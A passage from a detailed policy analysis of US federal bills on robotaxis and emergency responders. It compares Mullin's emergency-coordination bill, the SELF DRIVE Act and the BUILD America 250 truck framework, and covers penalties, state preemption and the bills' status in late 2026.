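The bill gives NHTSA two years to write a minimum standard for how companies enable responders to carry out every task the guides must cover. The agency would have to consult cities, emergency managers, the companies, and groups representing cyclists, pedestrians and disabled people, and consider existing standards written by private bodies.

The standard could become the most useful part of the bill. The guides only describe the methods a company has chosen, however slow, while a standard could set a limit, such as requiring that a firefighter be able to get a stopped car out of a lane within 60 seconds. It could also require an override that works without a phone call. But the bill sets no minimum performance level for the standard, so NHTSA could satisfy the bill with a much weaker rule.

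If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and NHTSA used all the time available, the main dates would be these:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Companies must notify local agencies and send them their instructions before operating |
| April 1, 2027 | Hotline open at all hours, with a response within 30 seconds |
| June 30, 2027 | Companies already operating submit their guides and rescue sheets; NHTSA issues its rule on geofence notices; companies must obey the notices and emergency orders |
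| January 1, 2029 | NHTSA issues the minimum standard |
| January 1, 2030 | Every covered vehicle must meet the standard |
| January 1, 2031 | Last date for vehicles with a one-year exemption |

Only vehicles already on public roads when NHTSA issued the standard could get the exemption.

The hotline and geofence duties would take effect even if NHTSA did nothing, but the deadline for complying with the standard runs from the date of the final rule, and the bill has no fallback if the agency is late. In 2012 Congress gave NHTSA a year to write a rule interpreting the factors that determine the size of its fines, but the final rule was not in place until early 2016, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Civil penalty*. A similar delay of about two and a half years would push compliance with the emergency standard to the middle of 2032.

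Companies would meanwhile keep building cars. If Waymo reached its reported target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, a standard requiring a physical switch or key would mean refitting a large fleet. A company that expects such a rule can design for it now, but the bill does not indicate what the standard will contain.

### How the bill would have changed the earlier cases

| Case | Most relevant clause | Probable effect |
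|---|---|---|
| Engine 2's station, San Francisco, June 2023 | Standard for moving a car | Crew waits less than the eight minutes it took |
| Harrison Street, August 2023 | Recovery of data and video | No change for the ambulance, but better evidence afterwards |
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Hotline | Much shorter waits on the phone, but many cars still stuck |
| Nueces Street, Austin, March 2026 | Geofence notice | Car kept away, if the notice had gone out in time |
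| Sixth and Guadalupe, Austin, March 2026 | Emergency orders | Depends on whether hand signals count |
| Gas explosion, Dallas, May 2026 | Guide and notice to agencies | Officer contacts the right staff sooner |
| Freeway work zones, 2026 | Geofence notice | Some entries prevented, by closing more road than necessary |
| School buses, and cars released too soon from hand signals | None for school buses; possibly emergency orders for hand signals | Little or none |

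In the Austin shooting, the Waymo stopped on Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first 911 call. If the city's automatic email had counted as a notice and gone out within six minutes, the bill's two-minute limit would have expired before the car stopped. City officials say Waymo took about half an hour to close the area, which would have been a violation under the bill, though Waymo might still have avoided a penalty by showing that the car's U-turn was an attempt to leave. Texas law doesn't let Austin require a zone at all.

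In Dallas, a rescue sheet would have told the deputy constable how to reach staff who work with emergency responders, instead of the passenger line. But the assistant on that line answered, and most of the delay came from the attempt to move the car remotely and the identity check that followed. Only the national standard could limit those steps, and it would not have applied to Waymo until 2030.

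A lesser-known incident supports that standard better than the Dallas one does. In August 2025 a driverless car became stranded near an active grass fire outside Redwood City, in Mullin's home county, and nobody could redirect it. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, reports that a California Highway Patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. A geofence notice can't move a car that is already stuck, and answering a call quickly helps little if the staff member can't move the car either.

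A state transport department could issue notices for the freeway closures along with its construction schedule. But the bill refers to a "geographic area", and a single lane is hard to mark off on a map, so a notice would probably keep robotaxis off the whole stretch of road. Notices would not help with the moving roadblock on Interstate 280, which lasted minutes and had no fixed location.

The Act doesn't clearly let officials use geofence notices for gridlock like that on July 4. The guides must explain how to reach a company during "major civic events", but the definition of a geofence notice doesn't mention them. The Voice of San Francisco's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026) reported that officials could use the notices for major events as well as emergencies. They probably could, by classifying a crowd of 100,000 people as a safety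 hazard. California's law is narrower and covers only sudden and unexpected occurrences.

### Detection and reporting

Mullin's press release repeats most of Morrison's list of things the cars fail to recognize, such as flashing lights, smoke and traffic cones. But Mullin's bill sets no test for detecting any of these things and doesn't require a car to pull over for a siren. A company whose cars regularly stopped in front of ambulances could still meet every deadline in the bill, as long as it answered the phone and its staff could move the cars.

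There is a reasonable case for leaving detection out. Nobody has yet written an objective test of how well a car handles a fire scene, and NHTSA has begun work on separate performance standards for automated driving. Answering a phone within 30 seconds is easy to define and check, and a quick way to move the car helps no matter what the software got wrong. But coordination begins only after somebody notices the problem, and a road worker in a closed lane may have no time to call.

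The bill's lack of a reporting requirement is harder to defend. The bill carefully defines an "unplanned stoppage event" to cover cars that interfere with responders, public transport or work zones, and cars stuck in a travel lane until someone retrieves them or remote staff help. This is much broader than California's "vehicle immobilization", which leaves out cars that drive on by themselves after remote staff answer a query. Many of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout would have met the bill's definition. But the bill uses the definition only to specify what the guides must explain.

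Mullin had already proposed reporting requirements in a separate bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies disclose their mileage and how often unplanned stops impede police, first responders and transit (Shaban, 2025, *Congressman wants to know how often driverless cars block police, public transit*). Passing only the newer bill would leave NHTSA dependent on complaints. The agency also could not check compliance with the 30-second rule, because the newer bill doesn't require companies to log calls.

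Local records show how much such reports would add. GrowSF, citing The San Francisco Standard, says the fire department's 31 recent reports of obstruction date from April 2025 onward, which is about two a month. The estimate of one report per 2.7 million miles makes blockages look rarer than they were, because it spreads those reports over all of Waymo's driving in the Bay Area, including miles driven before April 2025. Outsiders had to piece this together from press accounts, while each company already has the times and locations in its cars' logs.

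### What a violation would cost

The bill adds four of its subsections to 49 U.S.C. 30165, the law that sets civil penalties for breaches of vehicle safety rules. They cover:

- the documents and notices to local agencies (subsection c)
- compliance with the national standard (e)(3)
- the hotline (f)
- geofence notices and emergency orders (g)

The current maximum civil penalty is $27,874 per violation and about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to do something the law requires.

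If none of the dispatchers' 31 calls during the blackout had met the 30-second rule, the maximum fines would have totaled about $864,000. Five robotaxis that stayed inside a closed area could bring fines of about $139,000. Unlike California's coming fines, these don't require a car to block anyone for 30 minutes, so they could apply to the short blockages that make up nearly all known cases.

The geofence clause could also produce far larger penalties. It prohibits a company from operating a covered vehicle "unless it is compliant" with all geofence notices, and "it" could refer to the vehicle or to the company. If it refers to the company, one missed notice in Phoenix would make every Waymo in the country illegal to operate. The maximum penalty for 4,488 vehicles would be about $125 million. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, and the Secretary must weigh the gravity of a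 violation and can settle for less. But companies would still have good reason to ask Congress to change the wording.

The bill sets no separate penalty for leaving required content out of a guide. A company that omitted towing instructions would avoid a penalty unless NHTSA could show that the omission also broke the rule on submitting a guide in the official format. The bill also refers to "sections (c), (e)(3), (f), or (g)" when it means subsections of section 2, but courts usually overlook mistakes of that kind.

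A more serious weakness is that a company could delay an investigation by disputing NHTSA's authority to conduct it. NHTSA can inspect companies and demand records as necessary to enforce the existing chapter of vehicle safety law, but the bill's duties would be outside that chapter. The agency could reply that the penalties are inside it, and would probably have the stronger argument. The standard would also not be an ordinary federal motor vehicle safety standard. Manufacturers must recall vehicles that violate an ordinary standard, and nothing in the bill creates that duty.

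Only the federal government could collect the penalties. A fire chief left on hold could complain to NHTSA but couldn't sue, and a city would recover none of its costs. San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan is drafting a local fee to recover the cost of unnecessary emergency calls and delays caused by robotaxis, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

### What happens to state rules

The bill contains no language preempting state rules or preserving them. The SELF DRIVE Act, a competing House bill, would override state restrictions, according to Fox News.

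States could probably keep their own rules under Mullin's bill. The existing preemption clause in vehicle safety law protects only standards issued under that law, and the bill would create its standard separately. The bill also calls its standard a "minimum", which implies that states may go further. A company can usually satisfy both sets of rules by following the stricter rule on each point. In California, it would have a person answer the phone, as the state requires, and obey a geofence notice within two minutes of its issue, as the federal law would require.

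Courts can strike down a state rule that interferes with a federal one, even if the federal law has no explicit preemption clause. A company might argue that Congress chose a uniform national system and that extra state duties undermine it. One sentence preserving stricter state rules would prevent years of litigation, but Mullin would lose support among companies that want a single set of rules.

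The same omission makes the bill's effect on cities uncertain. Texas forbids its cities to regulate automated vehicles, while the bill would let any local government issue a binding notice. Federal law normally prevails over state law, but the Supreme Court has been reluctant to assume that Congress meant to free cities from their own states' control. In 2004 it held that a federal telecommunications law did not stop Missouri from barring its cities from offering telecommunications services. Whether Austin could close an area might therefore depend on a court ruling, or a state agency might have to issue the notice instead.

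### Support and prospects

San Francisco's government strongly supports the bill. Mayor Daniel Lurie, the police and fire chiefs and the city's transport director joined Mullin at the announcement. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) calls this a notable step for Lurie, who came into office promoting the city's technology companies. Lurie still wants robotaxis in the city. Cathy Chase, president of the lobbying group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, took a harder line at the event, where KQED reports that she wanted the cars measured against the best human drivers and warned that "we cannot and must not rely on luck".

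In ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker* (2026), fire chief Dean Crispen says many of the proposed practices were already in place in San Francisco. The bill would therefore change less there, although the city called for it most loudly, than in states that have no hotline or geofence rules. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) presents the bill as a replacement for protocols that vary by manufacturer.

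Press accounts disagree about whether Waymo supports the bill. ABC7 San Francisco and Maxwell both reported that it did, but Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) noted that Tiffany Moore, Waymo's head of federal policy, had not said. Moore's statement praised "minimum guidelines" and efforts to standardize how companies work with first responders, but did not endorse this bill. Mullin said at the announcement that he "would welcome their support", so he evidently didn't think he had it yet. Waymo has more reason to hesitate over the open-ended geofence power than over the hotline, since it already has to run one in California, where more than half its rides take place.

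Mullin expected bipartisan support, but the bill had no cosponsors by the end of August, according to PRIA. It was introduced on August 3, and the House referred it to two committees, Transportation and Infrastructure and Energy and Commerce, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10033* (2026). There is no sign of a hearing or a vote. Mullin's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Mullin, 2026), from a January hearing, shows that he sits on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handles vehicle safety. He does not sit on Transportation and Infrastructure, which is listed first.

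The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes in December, which is very unlikely. Mullin would then have to reintroduce it. The January 1 enactment date in the timetable is therefore only a convenient starting point, and every deadline would move with the new enactment date.

The bill's prospects may improve in the new Congress, because Democrats won the House in November. Fischer suggested in July that Congress could add emergency coordination duties to the law that funds roads and public transport, which it has to renew. The House transportation committee approved a five-year, $580 billion renewal in May, before Mullin announced his bill. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, has said he won't start that legislation from scratch, according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. He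 could add an amendment of a few pages without doing so, and Mullin has until the next round of negotiations to correct his bill's drafting.

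## Other bills in Congress and the question of state powers

Congress could add Mullin's bill to the renewal of the transportation law, which already includes rules for driverless trucks and buses but not for robotaxis. A separate proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act, would cover robotaxis and limit what states can require of them. Neither the renewal's existing rules nor the SELF DRIVE Act would require a company to answer a fire department's call or keep its cars out of a closed street, so much of their effect on emergency crews would depend on how much state law they overrode.

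### The SELF DRIVE Act's safety case

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, published a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026. It would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Latta introduced it in February as H.R. 7390.

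Under the introduced text, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a manufacturer could not sell a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), or introduce one into commerce, without developing a safety case for it. The safety case would describe the system and where it can operate, analyse the hazards, and give the "acceptance criteria" by which the company judged its performance. It would also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies. These matter most to emergency crews:

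- detecting and responding to objects and events, including emergency vehicles, emergency personnel and school buses
- complying with state and local traffic law
- safely reaching a minimal risk condition when necessary

The traffic-law competency is the most useful, because state law already tells drivers to pull over and leave a clear path for an ambulance. The competency that names emergency vehicles is weaker than it looks, because it requires a car only to "respond" to them, not to "respond appropriately" as it must to pedestrians and cyclists. A robotaxi that detects a siren and stops nose to nose with a fire engine would still count as responding. The bill also follows SAE in defining a minimal risk condition by the risk of a crash, so a car could reach one while blocking a narrow street.

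NHTSA could tighten this, since the bill lets it define the competencies in a safety standard, for example by requiring a car to clear the lane within a set time. But the agency would not have to, and until it did, each company would choose its own acceptance criteria. If a company accepted one blocked crew per 50,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week could block 80 crews a week without contradicting its safety case. NHTSA would not approve the safety case in advance and would see it only on request.

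Latta's bill is broader than current law in one respect. Existing vehicle safety law covers accidents and death or injury in them, so a delayed ambulance is hard to treat as a defect. The bill requires a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk "of accidents, death, or injury", which arguably includes a patient's death caused by a robotaxi delaying the paramedics.

The bill requires a safety case for each "ADS version" but doesn't define a version. If every software release counted, Waymo would have had to reconsider its safety case for school buses before the August 2025 release that made its cars drive past them. If only a new generation of hardware counted, Waymo could have issued that release without any new analysis.

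For vehicles without a steering wheel, the bill requires that someone inside be able to tell the car to stop safely and then get out safely. It bars NHTSA from requiring these vehicles to have manual controls whose only purpose is to support a human driver. The bill does not provide a way for a firefighter outside the vehicle to move it.

The text also mistakenly refers companies to paragraph 5 for a list of competencies that is in paragraph 4. A court would probably overlook that error, but it would have more difficulty deciding what "respond" means.

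### Driverless trucks in the BUILD America 250 Act

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, H.R. 8870, by 62 votes to 2 on May 22, 2026. Most of the bill funds roads and public transport, but one part would create a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, would oversee the framework.

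Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that commercial vehicles are those that are rated at 10,001 pounds or more, carry large numbers of passengers, or carry hazardous materials. Most robotaxis, including Waymo's cars and Zoox's pods, fall outside all three categories. A Waymo Jaguar weighs about half the threshold, and a vehicle carrying paying passengers qualifies by passenger capacity only if it is built or used for more than eight people, counting the driver. A driverless shuttle bus could be large enough to be covered.

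The framework is nevertheless more specific than the SELF DRIVE Act about what happens when a vehicle needs help:

| Subject | Requirement for driverless trucks and buses |
|---|---|
| Safety case | Evidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver |
| Remote staff | Based in the United States and licensed to drive commercial vehicles |
| Stopping | A description of any lights or digital messages that warn nearby road users |
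| Crashes | Reports of deaths, serious injuries, airbag deployments, tow-aways and collisions with people such as pedestrians |
| School buses and hazardous loads | A human operator on board |

The location rule would be a major change if Congress extended it to robotaxis. Unlike California's new law, it covers remote assistants as well as remote drivers, so it would apply to Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

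Accounts differ on whether the bill would limit how many trucks one person may oversee. *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* (Cannon, 2026) reported that the Transportation Department would have to set a cap. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), a law firm's article, lists the limit among topics on which an advisory committee would make recommendations. Cannon wrote before the House committee finished its work and the lawyers wrote afterwards, so the committee may have softened the requirement in between. Cannon and the lawyers may also have read the same clause differently.

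A cap on vehicles per worker would limit the longest wait for help in a mass stoppage. If one worker looks after *k* vehicles, all of them request help at once and each request takes *s* minutes, the last vehicle waits (*k* − 1) × *s* minutes. With two-minute requests, that is 84 minutes at Waymo's rough ratio of 43 cars to a worker and 18 minutes at ten to a worker. The drawback is that staff would be idle on ordinary days, as with the ratios in California's early drafts.

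The warning lights would help other drivers avoid a stopped truck but would not move it out of an ambulance's way. The bill may do more for crews by making the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck responsible for a human driver's real-time driving duties, which should include yielding to a fire engine. Sidley reads this clause mainly as settling who is liable, but it would also make clear whom the law holds to account when nobody is at the wheel of a truck. The SELF DRIVE Act contains no such clause for robotaxis.

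### What companies would report about stoppages

Mullin's AV Safety Data Act, which would require companies to report mileage and obstructive stops to NHTSA, is the proposal aimed most directly at counting blocked crews. Regulators need both figures to compare companies, because a company may report no blocked crews only because it has driven little. Suppose a small operator reports none in a million miles and a large one reports one per 2.7 million. The small operator's true rate could still be higher, since its record is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as about one per 330,000 miles.

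The SELF DRIVE Act would also collect mileage every quarter, but that duty would lapse after five years. Its national data repository would cover only crashes that involved a death, an injury that sent someone to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. Waymo's 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout and the blockages on Nueces Street and in Dallas would not have counted merely because a car had stopped. The 2023 collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine would have counted because the car's passenger went to hospital.

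The bill would also end NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order for vehicles with an ADS once companies had to comply with the new rule. If NHTSA had extended the order to cover obstructions by then, companies would no longer have to report those either, unless the agency required it in another regulation.

State agencies could see the crash data, but confidentiality rules would keep them from releasing protected business information. The bill defines those agencies as motor vehicle and transport departments or their equivalents, so a fire department probably would not qualify.

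The BUILD America 250 Act would make crash reporting permanent for trucks. According to Peters and colleagues, it would also order a study of whether NHTSA's current incident reports are adequate for public safety. The study could recommend collecting data on blocked emergency crews, but NHTSA or Congress would still have to act on the recommendation.

### The case for one national rule

Companies and the Transportation Department want a single set of federal rules. Secretary Sean Duffy announced the department's automated vehicle policy in April 2025 as a step toward a single national standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Latta and Dingell's draft in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), saying it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Fox News quoted Latta's complaint that there is "currently no federal framework for autonomous vehicles".

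The argument is strongest where a state would require a different vehicle or ban the technology. A company cannot practically build one braking system for Nevada and another for Arizona. A state that requires a human driver also loses the benefit of any crashes the cars would have prevented. The argument is stronger for trucks than for robotaxis, because a truck may cross several states in a day while a robotaxi usually stays in one metropolitan area. Even for trucks, the burden can be modest. Trucking Dive, a trade publication, reported that differing state rules had not slowed the driverless truck company Kodiak's expansion across three regions of the country.

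Hotline rules hardly need to be the same in every state, because a company that answers Californian callers within 30 seconds can do the same for Texans with the same staff and without changing its cars. Geofence notices are a better candidate for a national rule, because dispatchers in hundreds of cities might otherwise send them in incompatible formats. That would justify a federal format, but not a ban on state laws that require companies to obey the notices.

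The main objection is that Congress would remove state duties without replacing them. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about what he called a broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill at a February meeting, where concerns included preemption and insufficient data, according to Smart Cities Dive. Unions also opposed the bill, while an industry group representing Waymo backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

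Recent federal policy gives the objectors some reason for doubt. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary oversight program. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency expected few companies to join, and that safety groups had thought a voluntary program too weak. Withdrawing it may have been sensible, but NHTSA has no binding rule in force on how driverless cars must behave around emergency crews.

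### Which state duties would survive

Descriptions of the preemption clause vary a good deal. A lawyer quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* expected the January draft to cut the patchwork of state rules "to tatters". The clause in the bill that Latta introduced is narrower than that. It would stop states and cities from doing two things:

- prohibiting a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from selling an automated vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce, if the manufacturer has developed a safety case
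- requiring manufacturers to report information about the crashes that the federal repository covers

The clause also protects state and local authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, consumer protection and the environment. It doesn't mention operating permits or emergency response.

On its face, the clause would leave California's hotline and geofence duties alone, because neither prohibits selling a vehicle or requires a crash report. But California enforces those duties mainly through the DMV's power over permits, which is much more open to challenge under the clause. Waymo and Zoox put their cars into service themselves instead of selling them to the public, and a company would argue that refusing it a permit prohibits, at least in part, introducing its vehicles into commerce. NHTSA's practice gives that reading some support, since Zoox needed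 a federal exemption to put its own pods into paid service.

The DMV would reply that a permit governs where and how a car drives, which is traffic law. That argument would probably work better for the November order that took Waymo off California's freeways than for a refusal to let a company operate at all. The bill's wording weakens the state's position, because the bill takes effect when a company "develops" a safety case, even if NHTSA hasn't read it.

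For trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act would take a slower approach. It would confirm that the Transportation Department's existing power over state truck rules also covers driverless trucks. The department can set aside a state safety rule stricter than the federal one if the state rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with the federal rule, or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. Companies can't sue under this provision, so the department would have to act on each rule.

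The agency has seldom set aside state rules. Sidley's main example is a 2018 decision to set aside California's meal and rest breaks for truck drivers, which a federal appeals court upheld partly because it deferred to the agency's reading of the law. Courts no longer owe agencies that deference. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, from Rep. Fong's office, describes the framework as overriding state laws that require human drivers, and those laws would be the most likely to be set aside.

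| State duty or power | Robotaxis, under the SELF DRIVE Act | Trucks and buses, under BUILD America 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding to ambulances, and California's police notices | Protected as traffic law | Very likely survive |
| California's hotline, geofence and training duties | Survive, but may lose the permit as their sanction | Probably survive, as each has a safety benefit |
| California's civil penalties for obstruction, from 2028 | Probably survive | Probably survive |
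| California's reports of immobilized vehicles | Survive, except for details of covered crashes | Probably survive |
| California's deployment permit, test miles and state safety case | Most exposed | Exposed if the department finds too great a burden |
| California's bar on pods that remote staff cannot move, from 2028 | Exposed | Possibly exposed |
| Texas's authorization, and the power to revoke it | Exposed, except over matters such as insurance and registration | Exposed if the department finds too great a burden |
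| Texas's response plan for emergency crews | Plan survives, but refusing authorization for lack of one is doubtful | Probably survives |

These are predictions about how courts and officials would read untested language. Texas would have more to lose than the table suggests, because its control over authorization is nearly its only sanction. California could still use its new fines, but their 30-minute threshold would make them a weak substitute.

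Once NHTSA issued its safety-case standard, the preemption clause in existing law would apply to that standard too. California and Texas do not test how well a car recognizes a fire engine, so they would lose little now, but they might not be able to adopt such a test later. Injured people could still sue, since the bill preserves common-law liability.

The SELF DRIVE Act includes a promise not to limit local authority over traffic and congestion, but this would not help Texas cities such as Austin, because the state has already taken away their authority over robotaxis. Mullin's AV Safety Data Act concerns reporting, so there is no obvious reason it would affect hotline or permit rules.

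Congress could reduce the conflict by adding emergency response to the list of protected state powers, along with the power to suspend a dangerous fleet immediately. Companies would still get uniform vehicle design rules. They would probably resist the suspension power, because a power broad enough to keep Waymo out of closed lanes could also let a state suspend the cars simply because it wanted them gone. Requiring the state to present its evidence and allowing a quick court appeal would address much of that concern.

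### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The SELF DRIVE Act has not passed a full committee. The 12–11 vote that several February reports attributed to the House Energy and Commerce Committee took place in a subcommittee, according to FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). All 11 cosponsors listed there are Republicans. The full committee later approved a different bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, for inclusion in the transportation package. That bill would set a one-year deadline for deciding requests for exemptions from vehicle safety standards, but it left out the major provisions on automated driving. In June the committee's leaders still hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final package, according to Peters and colleagues. No later text appears to have been published.

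The AV Safety Data Act does not appear to have advanced since Mullin introduced it. Peters and colleagues reported in June that the Senate Commerce Committee was working on a bill covering both trucks and passenger vehicles. That bill could be the most important of the proposals for robotaxis, but the committee does not appear to have released it.

The transportation bill went furthest and then stalled. Committee leaders had aimed to replace the existing law before it expired on September 30. The Senate was already behind schedule in June, and its leading negotiators blamed the number of committees involved, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). In July the House committee's chairman, Sam Graves, postponed a floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*). The deadline passed without a new five-year law.

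After the November election, the advocacy group Transportation for America petitioned the committee to abandon the bill. The group mostly objected to its highway spending, but Wilson notes that safety groups also thought the bill would open the way to untested automated vehicles. Larsen refused to start again, saying that Congress was short of time and also had to deal with air traffic funding. He had negotiated the original bill with Graves, and only one member from each party voted against it in committee, so the truck framework has a good chance of returning in some form.

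Like Mullin's emergency response bill, all of these will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The SELF DRIVE Act is likely to change the most if it returns, because Democrats will control the committee and Dingell, the Democrat who helped write the first draft, refused to vote for the version Latta introduced. Even so, she told colleagues in February that she expected a bipartisan framework to become law. Her support may depend on stronger data requirements and more room for states to regulate, both of which would help emergency crews.
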